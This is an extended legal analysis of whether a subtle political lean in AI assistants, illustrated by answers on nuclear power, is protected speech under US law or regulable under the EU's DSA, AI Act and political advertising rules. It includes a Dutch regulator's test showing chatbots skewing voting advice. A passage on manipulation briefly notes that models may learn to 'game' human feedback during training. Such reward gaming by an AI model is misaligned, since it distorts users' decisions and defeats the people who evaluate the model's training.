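The main precedent for a balance requirement is *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). At the time, the FCC required broadcasters to cover public issues fairly, and a Pennsylvania radio station had refused to give a writer free airtime to answer a personal attack. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The FCC abandoned its general fairness rule in 1987. Barthold dismisses the scarcity argument as "poppycock", and it would be hard to extend to assistants anyway, since they don't need a frequency.

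Five years later, in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for newspapers. The *Miami Herald* had published two editorials attacking Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature. Florida law entitled candidates to a free reply of the same length, in an equally conspicuous place. The justices unanimously struck the law down, holding that a newspaper's choice of material and its treatment of public issues, "whether fair or unfair", are matters for its editors.

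The U.S. Supreme Court also adopted an early version of the over-correction argument, reasoning that editors facing penalties might decide that "the safe course is to avoid controversy". The evidence for this was thin. Florida had passed the law in 1913, and Tornillo's was only the second recorded case under it. It seems more likely that most editors had ignored the law for sixty years than that they had been avoiding controversy.

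The most recent major case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social networks moderate posts, because politicians there believed the networks were suppressing conservative views. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But a majority added that Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds. They wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law requiring an AI assistant to correct its lean on nuclear power would come very close to what the majority said a state may not do.

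*Moody* leaves more room for disclosure rules than for rules on balance. The justices told the lower courts to ask whether requiring platforms to explain individual moderation decisions would unduly burden their expression, which Just Security describes as a different standard from the one for rules on balance. A requirement to explain the order of facts in every answer would presumably fail that test. Publishing an annual figure for how far an assistant's answers lean to one side on energy questions would be far less work.

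Another problem, besides the burden, is that the lenient standard covers only factual and uncontroversial information. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against part of a California law that required social networks to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A statement that an assistant "leans towards nuclear power" could meet the same objection, since it depends on a contested baseline. Publishing the raw test results might be safer.

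### Is chatbot output speech?

These precedents protect assistants only if the First Amendment covers what they write, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether it does. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. According to the Free Speech Center, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it.

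Conway's doubts came from a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a separate opinion in *Moody* about whether any human has made an expressive choice if a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold replies that people choose the training data, training goals and safeguards. When Google's image generator produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, the public blamed Google, which changed the system. Barthold also cites a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a parade even though they let in almost everyone and had no particular message.

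How convincing this is depends on where the lean came from. If the company used the system prompt to tell the assistant to emphasise the benefits of reactors, that is plainly an editorial choice. If the lean came from raters who liked a reassuring tone, the company probably never chose it, though it did choose the raters. The majority in *Moody* expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the platform's own. An assistant tuned to whatever people liked would be closer to that case. Barthold would still protect it, as long as a human made a choice somewhere in the process.

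The company's claim to free speech is weakest when the slant is accidental, but the EU's code of practice covers accidental slant least clearly, because it uses the word "strategic".

Later developments don't resolve the question. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that *Garcia* settled without a definitive answer, and he thinks that many outputs deserve protection. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the case with a Georgia state court ruling that was more favorable to treating output as speech. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, according to Fox News. That case concerned human therapists, but it suggests that the Court will protect advice given in private conversation as well as published opinion.

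More rulings are likely. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a widow's claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Because cases like this involve deaths, judges may be reluctant to let a free-speech defence end them early. The company would be a much more sympathetic defendant in a case about an assistant's mild lean on energy policy.

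### Whose freedom?

Separating the company's rights from the user's makes the debate clearer. The company claims a right to decide what its product says. FIRE adds that the people who build and use the machine have rights, but the machine itself does not.

Barthold thinks the better argument rests on the user's right to receive information, which doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Barthold relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reasons that if Americans may read such propaganda without asking permission, they may read what a language model writes. The argument works well against a ban or a filter, but is less effective against disclosure, which takes nothing away from the user and adds a fact about the source.

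The user also has an interest in forming opinions freely, and this interest can support regulation. Article 11 of the Charter and Article 10 of the Convention separately protect the freedom to hold opinions and the freedom to express them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits some restrictions on expression but none on holding an opinion. In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned that algorithmic persuasion could affect people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. On this view, a state that acts against covert influence is protecting free thought.

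The argument for leaving everything to the reader has a gap. Barthold's ideal citizen sees ideas, weighs them and decides. A user can do that with a single answer about reactors, but not with a pattern spread over a year of bills, essays and news summaries, because nobody sees the pattern without running tests.

But a right against covert influence is hard to limit. Schoolbooks, advertisements and newspapers all shape opinions in ways that people don't notice. Barthold quotes a 1985 appeals court decision that lists "reporters' biases" among the influences on culture that the First Amendment protects, "however insidious". If a six-in-ten lean violated the freedom to hold opinions, so would most journalism. The right has also mainly protected people against the state, and courts would have to extend it a long way to require action against a company whose assistant mentions Finland more often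 than Flamanville. The right better supports measures that make influence visible than measures that replace one influence with another.

### Duties that dictate no viewpoint

Supporters of the DSA can also rebut the accusation that officials write an assistant's answers. They can reply that a duty to manage risk does not restrict any opinion, because the company chooses both the baseline and the remedy.

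This argument is less convincing at the enforcement stage. If the Commission rejects OpenAI's judgement that a measured lean is acceptable, it can hardly explain why without some idea of what the right figure is. Barthold makes a similar point about American proposals for a "duty of care" on AI services, arguing that when the product is speech, the duty becomes "a duty to censor".

A lawsuit in Colorado raises the same issue. xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's AI Act, which is meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by requiring risk management, yearly assessments and disclosure. These look like process duties, but xAI's complaint, quoted in Law360's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), calls the law an effort to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination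 Law* explains that xAI also challenges the disclosure duties as compelled speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

xAI's argument is easier to make in Colorado than it would be against a duty to measure slant, because the state's law takes a position on what counts as discrimination. A duty to run tests and publish the results takes no position on reactors. Once a regulator can also punish a company for changing too little, the difference becomes small.

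### A few companies already choose

The remaining reply is that assistants' answers can be slanted even if the law stays out, because a handful of companies already decide how assistants describe nuclear power to millions of people. No one elected those companies, while a regulator is at least accountable to courts and, indirectly, to voters.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered almost exactly this argument in *Tornillo*. Its opinion describes at length how newspapers had merged into chains, how only 4 percent of large cities still had effective competition, and how editorial opinion had become more uniform as a result. The justices didn't deny any of this, but they held that government control over what newspapers print was still unconstitutional. In *Moody* the majority again rejected rules requiring balance as a cure for private power, but noted that the government may enforce competition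 law.

European judges give the argument more weight. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that states have a positive duty to ensure effective pluralism in broadcasting. The company in that case had won a television licence but waited years for frequencies, so the ruling supports opening the market more directly than supervising content. A regulator that imposed the same standard on every large assistant could even reduce variety, by replacing several companies' different leanings with a single official one.

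If competing assistants lean the same way, as the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly did, those who want the state to stay out have to accept that lean to keep officials from interfering with the answers. Justice Byron White accepted a similar tradeoff for newspapers in *Tornillo*, writing that society must live with the risk that some views will go unheard.

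## Whether slant counts as prohibited manipulation

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), applies to assistants of every size, whether or not they search the web, so it avoids the DSA's scope problems. Cumulative slant has some of the features the ban describes, because users can't see it and nobody has to intend it. But the nuclear-power example almost certainly falls outside the ban, which requires both a substantially distorted decision and significant harm to somebody.

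### The ban and the Commission's reading of it

The ban applies only if an AI system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting how a person or group behaves by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

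The most detailed interpretation of the ban on manipulation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The Commission says a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). They don't cover the two prohibitions added in 2026, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out, but they still indicate how the Commission understands the ban on manipulation.

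Legislators widened this ban before adopting it. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to distort behaviour, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The final text adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and unintended distortion of behaviour.

The Commission nevertheless wants authorities to interpret all the prohibitions narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedoms. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it refers to the Act's aim of "a high level of protection" and recommends a comprehensive approach to harm, so both sides of a dispute over whether slant is prohibited could quote the Commission.

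The ban applies to the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them, even if the service is free. The Commission gives a general-purpose chatbot as one example, and expects the provider to build in safeguards against manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. A newspaper with a chatbot on its website would also have duties. Because the Act exempts purely personal use, the ban would not apply to a private user who asks for a one-sided letter to a member of parliament.

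### Is a lean a technique?

A slant that nobody notices could plausibly count as a subliminal technique. According to the Commission, such techniques leave a person unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions or their "value- and opinion-formation". A user who reads the benefits of nuclear power first in six texts out of ten doesn't know about the slant or any effect it has on their opinions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the reference to opinions highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply.

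Most of the Commission's examples, such as images that flash past too quickly to register and words hidden under other sounds, are very different from slant. The user in the Finland example consciously reads every sentence about the repository but doesn't notice how often such sentences come first. That is a statistical pattern across a year of texts, which is hard to call a hidden stimulus.

The example of misdirection fits better. A system misdirects someone if it draws their attention to some content so that they don't notice other content, often by exploiting cognitive biases. An answer that opens with safety figures and leaves construction costs to the last line arguably does this. But so do most newspaper headlines, and it is very unlikely that the Commission meant to treat ordinary emphasis like a flashed image.

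The Commission interprets the word "purposefully" broadly, so it does not exclude accidental slant from the category of manipulative techniques. A technique qualifies if it "objectively" aims to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, even if no human intends this. A model can learn manipulative techniques from training data that contains many of them, or because they help it to "game" the human feedback used in training.

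A slant that comes from raters could begin to resemble gamed feedback if, for example, the model learned that soothing readers earned high marks whatever the facts about reactors. But the learned behavior would still have to be manipulative, and a habit of mentioning one side's true facts first usually isn't.

The Commission's interpretation may also be useful outside Article 5. If a company argued that "strategic" in the code of practice requires a human plan, it would have to explain why "purposefully" does not require one in Article 5.

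Manipulative behaviour is exempt if it is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. A company that regularly tests its answers on contested topics and corrects any lean it finds would have a good defence. But a company would struggle to call a lean towards nuclear power incidental if it had found the lean and kept it because users like it.

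Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. Every statement in the example is true, but under a principle the Commission borrows from consumer law, accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. An answer on construction costs that left out Flamanville might mislead in this sense, but one that mentioned it in the fourth sentence instead of the first probably would not.

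The Commission also accepts that an assistant that incidentally invents facts may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health, education and elections. If the ban allows some outright errors, it should also allow a mild difference in emphasis. But a provider can't easily keep a general-purpose assistant out of sensitive contexts, because people will use it for school essays and questions about elections whatever the provider intended.

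### Slant and lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion. The Commission uses several criteria to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and slant resembles persuasion under some of them and manipulation under others.

Persuasion presents arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions, and the information is relevant and accurate. Judged by their content, true statements about carbon emissions and deaths per unit of electricity meet this description.

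Slanted answers fall well short on openness. People should be told a persuasive system's objectives and how it works, and be helped to evaluate what they read. They should also know about any attempt to influence them, so they can choose whether to go along with it. In the example, nobody tells the user that the assistant's answers are slanted, and the company may not know either.

Another criterion for manipulation is who benefits. Manipulation often serves the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion tends to align their interests. An accidental slant on energy policy may not benefit anyone in particular. But Microsoft and Google, which both make assistants, have signed contracts for nuclear power to supply their data centres, so a regulator might not assume they are indifferent to energy policy.

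A practice is also less likely to be prohibited if it complies with other laws on transparency, fairness and individual rights. The Commission's main example is data protection law. By the same reasoning, Article 5 would probably be harder to enforce against a company that had carried out a diligent risk assessment under the DSA.

The legal researcher Théo Antunes defines persuasion more narrowly. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports that he distinguishes five forms of AI influence and that only persuasion, which works "through logical reasoning", has positive connotations. Mentioning a fact earlier in more texts isn't reasoning, so slant would not count as persuasion under this definition.

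Even so, influence can fall outside lawful persuasion without being prohibited, because a regulator still has to establish every condition in Article 5. Slant is probably too hidden to be persuasion as the Commission describes it and too mild to be manipulation. The same is true of much everyday influence.

### A decision that the user would not otherwise have taken

The ban concerns behaviour, so a changed opinion is not enough by itself. The Commission does say that an appreciable impairment can affect "opinion- and belief-formation", and a regulator could therefore consider how slant shaped someone's views on reactors. But those views must then lead to a decision, such as voting in a referendum on nuclear power, writing to a member of parliament or choosing a different electricity supplier.

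The effect on the decision must be substantial. The Commission contrasts a substantial effect with "a minor influence" and interprets "appreciable impairment" as a substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. The influence in the example looks very much like a minor one, because the user can still consult any other source and the assistant doesn't put the benefits first in four texts out of ten.

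Supporters of a broader reading could point to the Commission's view that an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. But hardly anyone understands that last point about any assistant, so if the requirement were taken literally, almost no decision made with an assistant's help would be informed. It is more sensible to treat missing some information as different from having a substantially reduced ability to decide.

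Another problem is that regulators should normally look at the decision of the "average" individual in the group that the system affects. Suppose that two million people use the assistant before a referendum on reactors, and its lean changes the vote of one in 500. Those 4,000 votes could settle a very close result, but the average user would have voted the same way without the assistant.

The Commission adapts a consumer-law test based on how a typical person would react, which doesn't require proof that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour. This usually helps regulators, but it may hinder them in cases of slant, because a rare reaction isn't typical even if many people have it in total.

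The Commission allows authorities to look at specific individuals when the average person is a poor guide, for example because the manipulation is personalised. That doesn't help if nobody can tell which 4,000 voters changed their minds. The better argument, though untested, is that Article 5 refers to the behaviour of "a group of persons", and the group as a whole voted differently.

If the effect were large enough, the absence of intent would not matter. A regulator would also not have to wait for a referendum, because the system only has to be capable of distorting decisions, judged by scientific knowledge and information about its real impact.

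### What significant harm means

Harm is the hardest condition to satisfy. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and says that broader harm to society may compound them. Its examples include a chatbot that encourages suicide and another that offers fraudulent products. Someone who becomes more favourable to reactors and votes accordingly has not suffered comparable harm.

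A regulator who argued that the reactor itself is the harm would be ruling that nuclear plants are bad for people, which is the question the voters were deciding. If the plant turns out like Flamanville, voters may pay for the cost overruns through their bills or taxes. But someone who thinks the plant would prevent deaths from air pollution would call the same outcome a benefit.

The harm could instead be the loss of autonomy or a less fair public debate. But Article 5 already requires an impaired decision as a separate condition, so if the impairment also counted as the significant harm, the harm condition would add nothing.

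There is a reasonable textual argument for reading "significant harm" more widely. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act required "physical or psychological harm", whereas the final text requires only "significant harm". Recital 29 mentions effects on health and financial interests, but the words "in particular" suggest that these are examples. Recital 28 describes prohibited practices as contradicting EU values, including democracy. A court could conclude that distorting a referendum does significant harm to a group of persons. This would mean disregarding the Commission's advice to interpret the ban narrowly, which a court is free to do.

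The guidelines are more helpful on gradual harm. Under recital 29, harm can accumulate over time, and the Commission considers cumulative effects, the number of people affected, and the harm's duration when judging whether it is significant. It derives these factors by analogy from other EU laws, citing two environmental judgments, one on cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea and the other on a road scheme near Galway. The analogy is promising for slant because environmental authorities are used to small amounts of damage that add up, and must assess a project's effects in combination with those of other projects.

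But the Commission also says that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". Harm can therefore build up in one person, such as a teenager who becomes more depressed over months of conversations, but it apparently can't consist only of tiny effects on millions of people, which is what cumulative slant involves. Two paragraphs later, the Commission tells authorities to consider "systemic, indirect adverse impacts", which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. An ambitious regulator would rely on the later passage.

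Even deliberate political targeting may not cause the "significant harm" that the prohibition requires. The Future of Privacy Forum compares this threshold with the "significant effect" that triggers EU data protection rules on automated decisions. Profiling people for political messages could have a significant effect on them without causing significant harm. Cumulative slant is a much weaker practice, since it needn't involve profiling anyone.

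### A plausible causal link

The causal link only has to be plausible, so a regulator would not need to trace a particular vote to a particular answer. The Commission asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. The system's opacity may also affect the conclusion, though the Commission doesn't explain which side it would favour.

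Influences the company can't control or foresee don't count against it. In the nuclear-power example, these would include a year of rising bills, news reports and conversations with friends, all of which could easily influence someone's view of reactors more than the assistant does.

The Future of Privacy Forum counts the causal link as a fifth condition, while the Commission lists only four. The difference matters little here, because without significant harm the regulator has nothing to link the slant to.

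### Changing one fact at a time

The nuclear-power example fails on more than one condition, so a single change may not bring it within the ban.

*False claims.* Suppose the assistant repeatedly tells users that spent fuel becomes harmless within ten years. This is probably a deceptive technique, unless it is an incidental error of the kind the Commission excuses. Some users might vote differently as a result, but they would not suffer significant harm of a recognised type. The answer changes if the falsehood concerns safety. An assistant that told people near a damaged reactor to ignore an order to stay indoors would put them in physical danger.

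Suppose a reactor manufacturer secretly pays for the slant. The slant now has a purpose and a beneficiary, and the answers would be hard to describe as lawful persuasion. But the user's opinion about reactors does no more harm than before, so the ban probably still doesn't apply, though advertising law might. If the assistant instead steered people into investing their savings in the manufacturer's risky bonds, significant financial harm would be much easier to show.

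Suppose the assistant tailors its replies to a personal weakness. It remembers that one user is anxious and mentions radiation in every reply, because fear keeps them talking. The Commission gives messages that exploit individual vulnerabilities as an example of purposeful manipulation, and a regulator could consider the effect on this particular user. The outcome then depends on what the user does. Signing a petition against reactors causes no significant harm, but taking iodine tablets every day could cause it, because the tablets can damage the thyroid.

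If the user is a child, Article 5(1)(b) becomes relevant. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. It also requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm. But a regulator doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the user's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired, because people in these groups may be less able to protect themselves. The Commission adds that a risk acceptable for adults can be unacceptable for children, and it mentions the shaping of children's values and beliefs.

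The child in the example, who gets help with an essay on climate change, would probably still not be protected, because an assistant that gives children the same slightly slanted facts as everyone else isn't exploiting their age. Similarly, the Commission doesn't automatically regard it as exploitation when a system disadvantages poorer people because of biased training data. It takes a different view if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is reasonably likely, and does nothing.

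The Commission's example closest to political slant also comes under Article 5(1)(b). In it, a chatbot detects discontent among migrants and, in answering their questions, pushes them towards extremist views, including violence against other people. Answers that change opinions can therefore fall within Article 5. But violence is an obvious significant harm, and an essay that favours reactors involves no comparable harm.

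The table summarises these inferences. The last row applies Article 5(1)(b) and the others Article 5(1)(a).

| Version of the example | Prohibited technique or exploitation? | Materially distorted decision? | Significant harm? | Prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| False claims about spent fuel | Probably | Possibly | No | Probably not |
| False safety advice during an accident | Probably | Yes | Yes, physical | Probably |
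| Secretly sponsored lean on energy policy | Probably | Doubtful | No | Probably not |
| Secretly sponsored sale of risky bonds | Probably | Probably | Yes, if losses are large | Probably |
| Playing on one user's anxiety | Yes | Probably | Only if their health suffers | Depends on the harm |
| Same mild slant, child user | No | Doubtful | No | No |

Harm decides most of these cases, but harm alone isn't enough to make slant prohibited manipulation. Suppose the assistant mentioned a painkiller's benefits first in six answers out of ten, and the drug had dangerous side effects. The possible harm would be physical and serious, but the slant would be too slight to count as substantially distorting the average user's decision, unless the answers also left out the side effects.

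### Enforcement since February 2025

About a year after the Article 5 prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the first instalment of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of prohibitions, still described a lack of practical experience with them.

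The timetable partly explains this. The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but its chapter on market surveillance has applied only since August 2026. In May 2026, member states were still designating their authorities. The Commission thinks the prohibitions have direct effect, which would let anyone affected ask a national court for an injunction even before those authorities were in place. But a user would first have to know that the assistant was slanted.

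For its review, the Commission analysed 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. A significant number were political disinformation campaigns, largely involving deepfakes. The Commission concluded that the bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b) may cover some of the systems involved, if all the conditions are met. The database relies mostly on media reports, so it contains incidents that someone noticed and a journalist chose to cover. A small slant in answers about electricity bills could affect millions of people without appearing in the database.

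The Commission also consulted the public. Slightly more than 10 percent of the 547 responses proposed new prohibitions, including a ban on AI-generated personas used for political messaging. The Commission decided that this practice didn't appear to meet the threshold, given the current state of the technology and the recorded incidents. An invented person who campaigns for a party is a more obvious deception than an answer that puts Finland before Flamanville, so a proposal to ban slant would presumably have failed too.

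The Commission reads the existing ban narrowly, as its treatment of "nudification" apps shows. These apps produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Although they can severely harm victims, the Commission concluded that neither Article 5(1)(a) nor Article 5(1)(b) covered them, because they don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. Legislators therefore wrote a separate prohibition.

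The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added that prohibition, suggest how legislators might approach unintended slant. A provider can breach the prohibition without intending its system to produce such images, if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Slant is reproducible too, since anyone can ask an assistant the same questions many times. But the recitals defend the restriction on free expression partly on the ground that it is closely tailored, and they list the body parts that a prohibited image must show. Legislators would find it much harder to specify which true facts about nuclear power an assistant must not mention first too often.

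## Whether slant counts as influencing an election

EU election rules require a connection with a vote, which the three main rules define differently. They don't require proof of harm, a condition most cases under the AI Act's ban on manipulation fail to meet. The three rules do little about the nuclear-power example in an ordinary year. An assistant that tells people which party to vote for is more likely to be covered, and the AI Act may treat it as a high-risk system from December 2027.

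### What "intended" means

Point 8(b) of Annex III to the AI Act makes a system high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or for influencing how people vote. The category leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software for scheduling rallies. Negotiators added the category late, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. AlgoSoc immediately noticed that the wording raised questions about definitions.

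A company could still offer a system classed as high-risk, but it would have to examine the training data for certain biases, among other duties. That duty would be the main reason for anyone worried about slant to want the system classed as high-risk, since no other part of the AI Act plainly requires such an examination.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a general assistant, so on the plain wording it isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) mostly confirm this. A system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". A social network's ordinary recommender system therefore stays outside the category, even though the Commission accepts that it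 can influence political opinions. Classification doesn't depend on results, so a campaign's chatbot is high-risk even if it persuades nobody, and a general assistant stays outside the category even if it accidentally swings a referendum.

The draft complicates this by saying that general-purpose systems fall outside point 8(b) if they "offer sufficient safeguards against a use influencing electoral processes". The Commission's examples are a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice and one that provides only neutral, factual information about elections. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy infers that a chatbot without such safeguards can count as a voting-advice tool, and complains that the Commission buried this point instead of stating it as a rule.

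The inference is reasonable but uncertain. A missing safeguard is odd evidence of a company's intent, and the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that a system must be developed for use in the context of an election or referendum. But if a company knows its assistant regularly recommends parties and lets it continue, it can't easily call those recommendations incidental. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, and they won't bind the courts.

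### Who a message is for

Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, covers messages by or on behalf of political actors such as parties, candidates and ministers. It also covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process. Both kinds of message normally involve payment, in-house work or a wider campaign.

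The reference to legislation makes the regulation broader than point 8(b) in one respect. If a reactor manufacturer pays for advertisements urging parliament to pass a nuclear bill, the regulation applies even if the next election is years away. The advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor, with a notice giving details such as the amount paid.

"Designed" works here much as "intended" does in the AI Act. A lean that the model picked up from its training data isn't designed to influence anything. Payment isn't required, because in-house work can be enough. If an AI company used a system prompt to instruct its assistant to build support for a "yes" vote on reactors, the answers might be political advertising by the company itself. That reading seems untested, and an authority would still have to show a clear and substantial link between the answers and their potential to influence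 the vote.

### What the Commission recommends before elections

The Commission's 2024 election guidelines explain how the largest platforms and search engines should apply the DSA's risk duty to elections. They aren't binding, but the Commission expects a company that departs from them to show that its own measures work equally well.

For generative AI, the Commission recommends labelling realistic fakes, basing answers about the voting process on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, and warning users about possible errors. It also recommends that companies measure the accuracy of their answers on electoral topics and deliberately try to make their systems misbehave, so that they find faults before voters do. These recommendations mainly concern false or fabricated content, and none prohibits expressing an opinion. An assistant could follow them all and still mention the safety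 record of reactors first in six texts out of ten.

The stronger measures are temporary. The Commission suggests starting them one to six months before a vote and keeping them in place for at least a month after it.

### Three cases

The table applies the rules to ChatGPT as if they were all in force, although the DSA's strictest duties and point 8(b) don't apply to it yet.

| Case | AI Act, point 8(b) | Regulation 2024/900 | DSA election guidelines |
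|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-power example in an ordinary year | Not high-risk | Not political advertising | Not relevant, though the general risk duty continues |
| Same slant before a referendum on reactors | Probably not high-risk | Answers not covered; nearby advertisements may be | Relevant, but they address accuracy more than balance |
| User asks which party to vote for | Possibly high-risk if there are no safeguards | Not covered unless someone paid for or designed the advice | Relevant if the DSA covers the answer |

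The referendum does not change the assistant's answers or the company's intentions, but a question about reactor safety now bears directly on a decision the user is about to make. This makes the slant more serious as a systemic risk under the DSA. OpenAI would have trouble defending a risk assessment that ignored energy questions in a country about to vote on energy.

A campaign group's own chatbot would be treated differently, because the European Commission lists chatbots that political actors use to win support for "a candidate or policy" as high-risk. If the "yes" campaign built one on OpenAI's model, that chatbot would be high-risk but ChatGPT would not, even though ChatGPT might give very similar answers to far more people. If the campaign only used the model to draft slogans that its staff then reviewed and published, the drafting tool would not be high-risk either.

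The advertisements that ChatGPT now carries in Europe complicate the referendum case. Suppose a reactor manufacturer buys the space beside answers about electricity bills. If it urges people to vote yes, the advertisement is clearly political. If it only praises clean, reliable power, the advertisement might be ordinary commercial advertising in most years but political advertising in the month before the referendum, because authorities must consider the timing and audience as well as the words. A manufacturer controlled from outside the EU couldn't sponsor political advertising about the referendum in the three months before the vote.

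The answer beside the advertisement remains unregulated unless the manufacturer's money affects its wording. A labelled advertisement for reactors could therefore appear next to an unlabelled answer that also favours reactors. Some readers might trust the answer more because only the advertisement is labelled.

OpenAI may avoid much of this by refusing political advertising. When it announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that advertisements wouldn't appear near sensitive topics such as politics. Google and Meta had stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the regulation took full effect. But refusing political advertisements removes only the paid influence. The slant in a company's answers remains, and voters lose some of the labelled messages that might have countered it.

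### The Dutch test of voting advice

Most people still do not ask an AI assistant how to vote, but young people are more likely to. In a Dutch survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 percent of those aged 55 and over.

Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested what AI assistants would tell such people. It gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in the Dutch parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and asked for voting advice. It then compared the advice with results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online tools that match users' answers on policy statements with the parties' positions (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*).

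Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement, *AP warns* (2025), reports that in more than 56 percent of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so in over 80 percent of cases. Several parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the profile exactly matched their views. The PVV came first in about 30 percent of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25 percent, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

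These are large errors. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so if each had the same number of profiles and every profile were matched to its own party, those two would have come first about 13 percent of the time. Some confusion between parties with similar positions is understandable, but not enough to put these two first four times as often as expected.

Joost van der Burgt, the project's manager, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model picks whichever party looks like the safe choice at one end of the spectrum. That fits the two parties the chatbots recommended most, which were also forecast to gain the most seats. It fits less well with the chatbots' surprisingly frequent recommendations of JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with much less media coverage.

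Because parties publish their positions, the test has a baseline that most people would accept, and advice can be wrong in a fairly ordinary sense. A test on nuclear power would lack that baseline. The test also shows that a large lean can escape notice. A left-wing voter who is told to support GroenLinks-PvdA has no reason to be suspicious, and only someone who looks at thousands of recommendations can see that the smaller left-wing parties are almost never recommended.

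The authority concluded that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and consistency. This is a sensible aim for the law, but it has a weakness as a reading of point 8(b). That rule depends on what a system is for, and the authority also says that the chatbots "were not developed as voting aids".

The Commission's draft, published seven months later, gives the authority some support. It lists AI tools that recommend parties based on a voter's views as high-risk, on the grounds that personalised recommendations can steer people towards particular parties. Combined with the passage on safeguards, this could also cover a general assistant that freely gives such advice. A traditional questionnaire with fixed scoring would not be covered, because it doesn't meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

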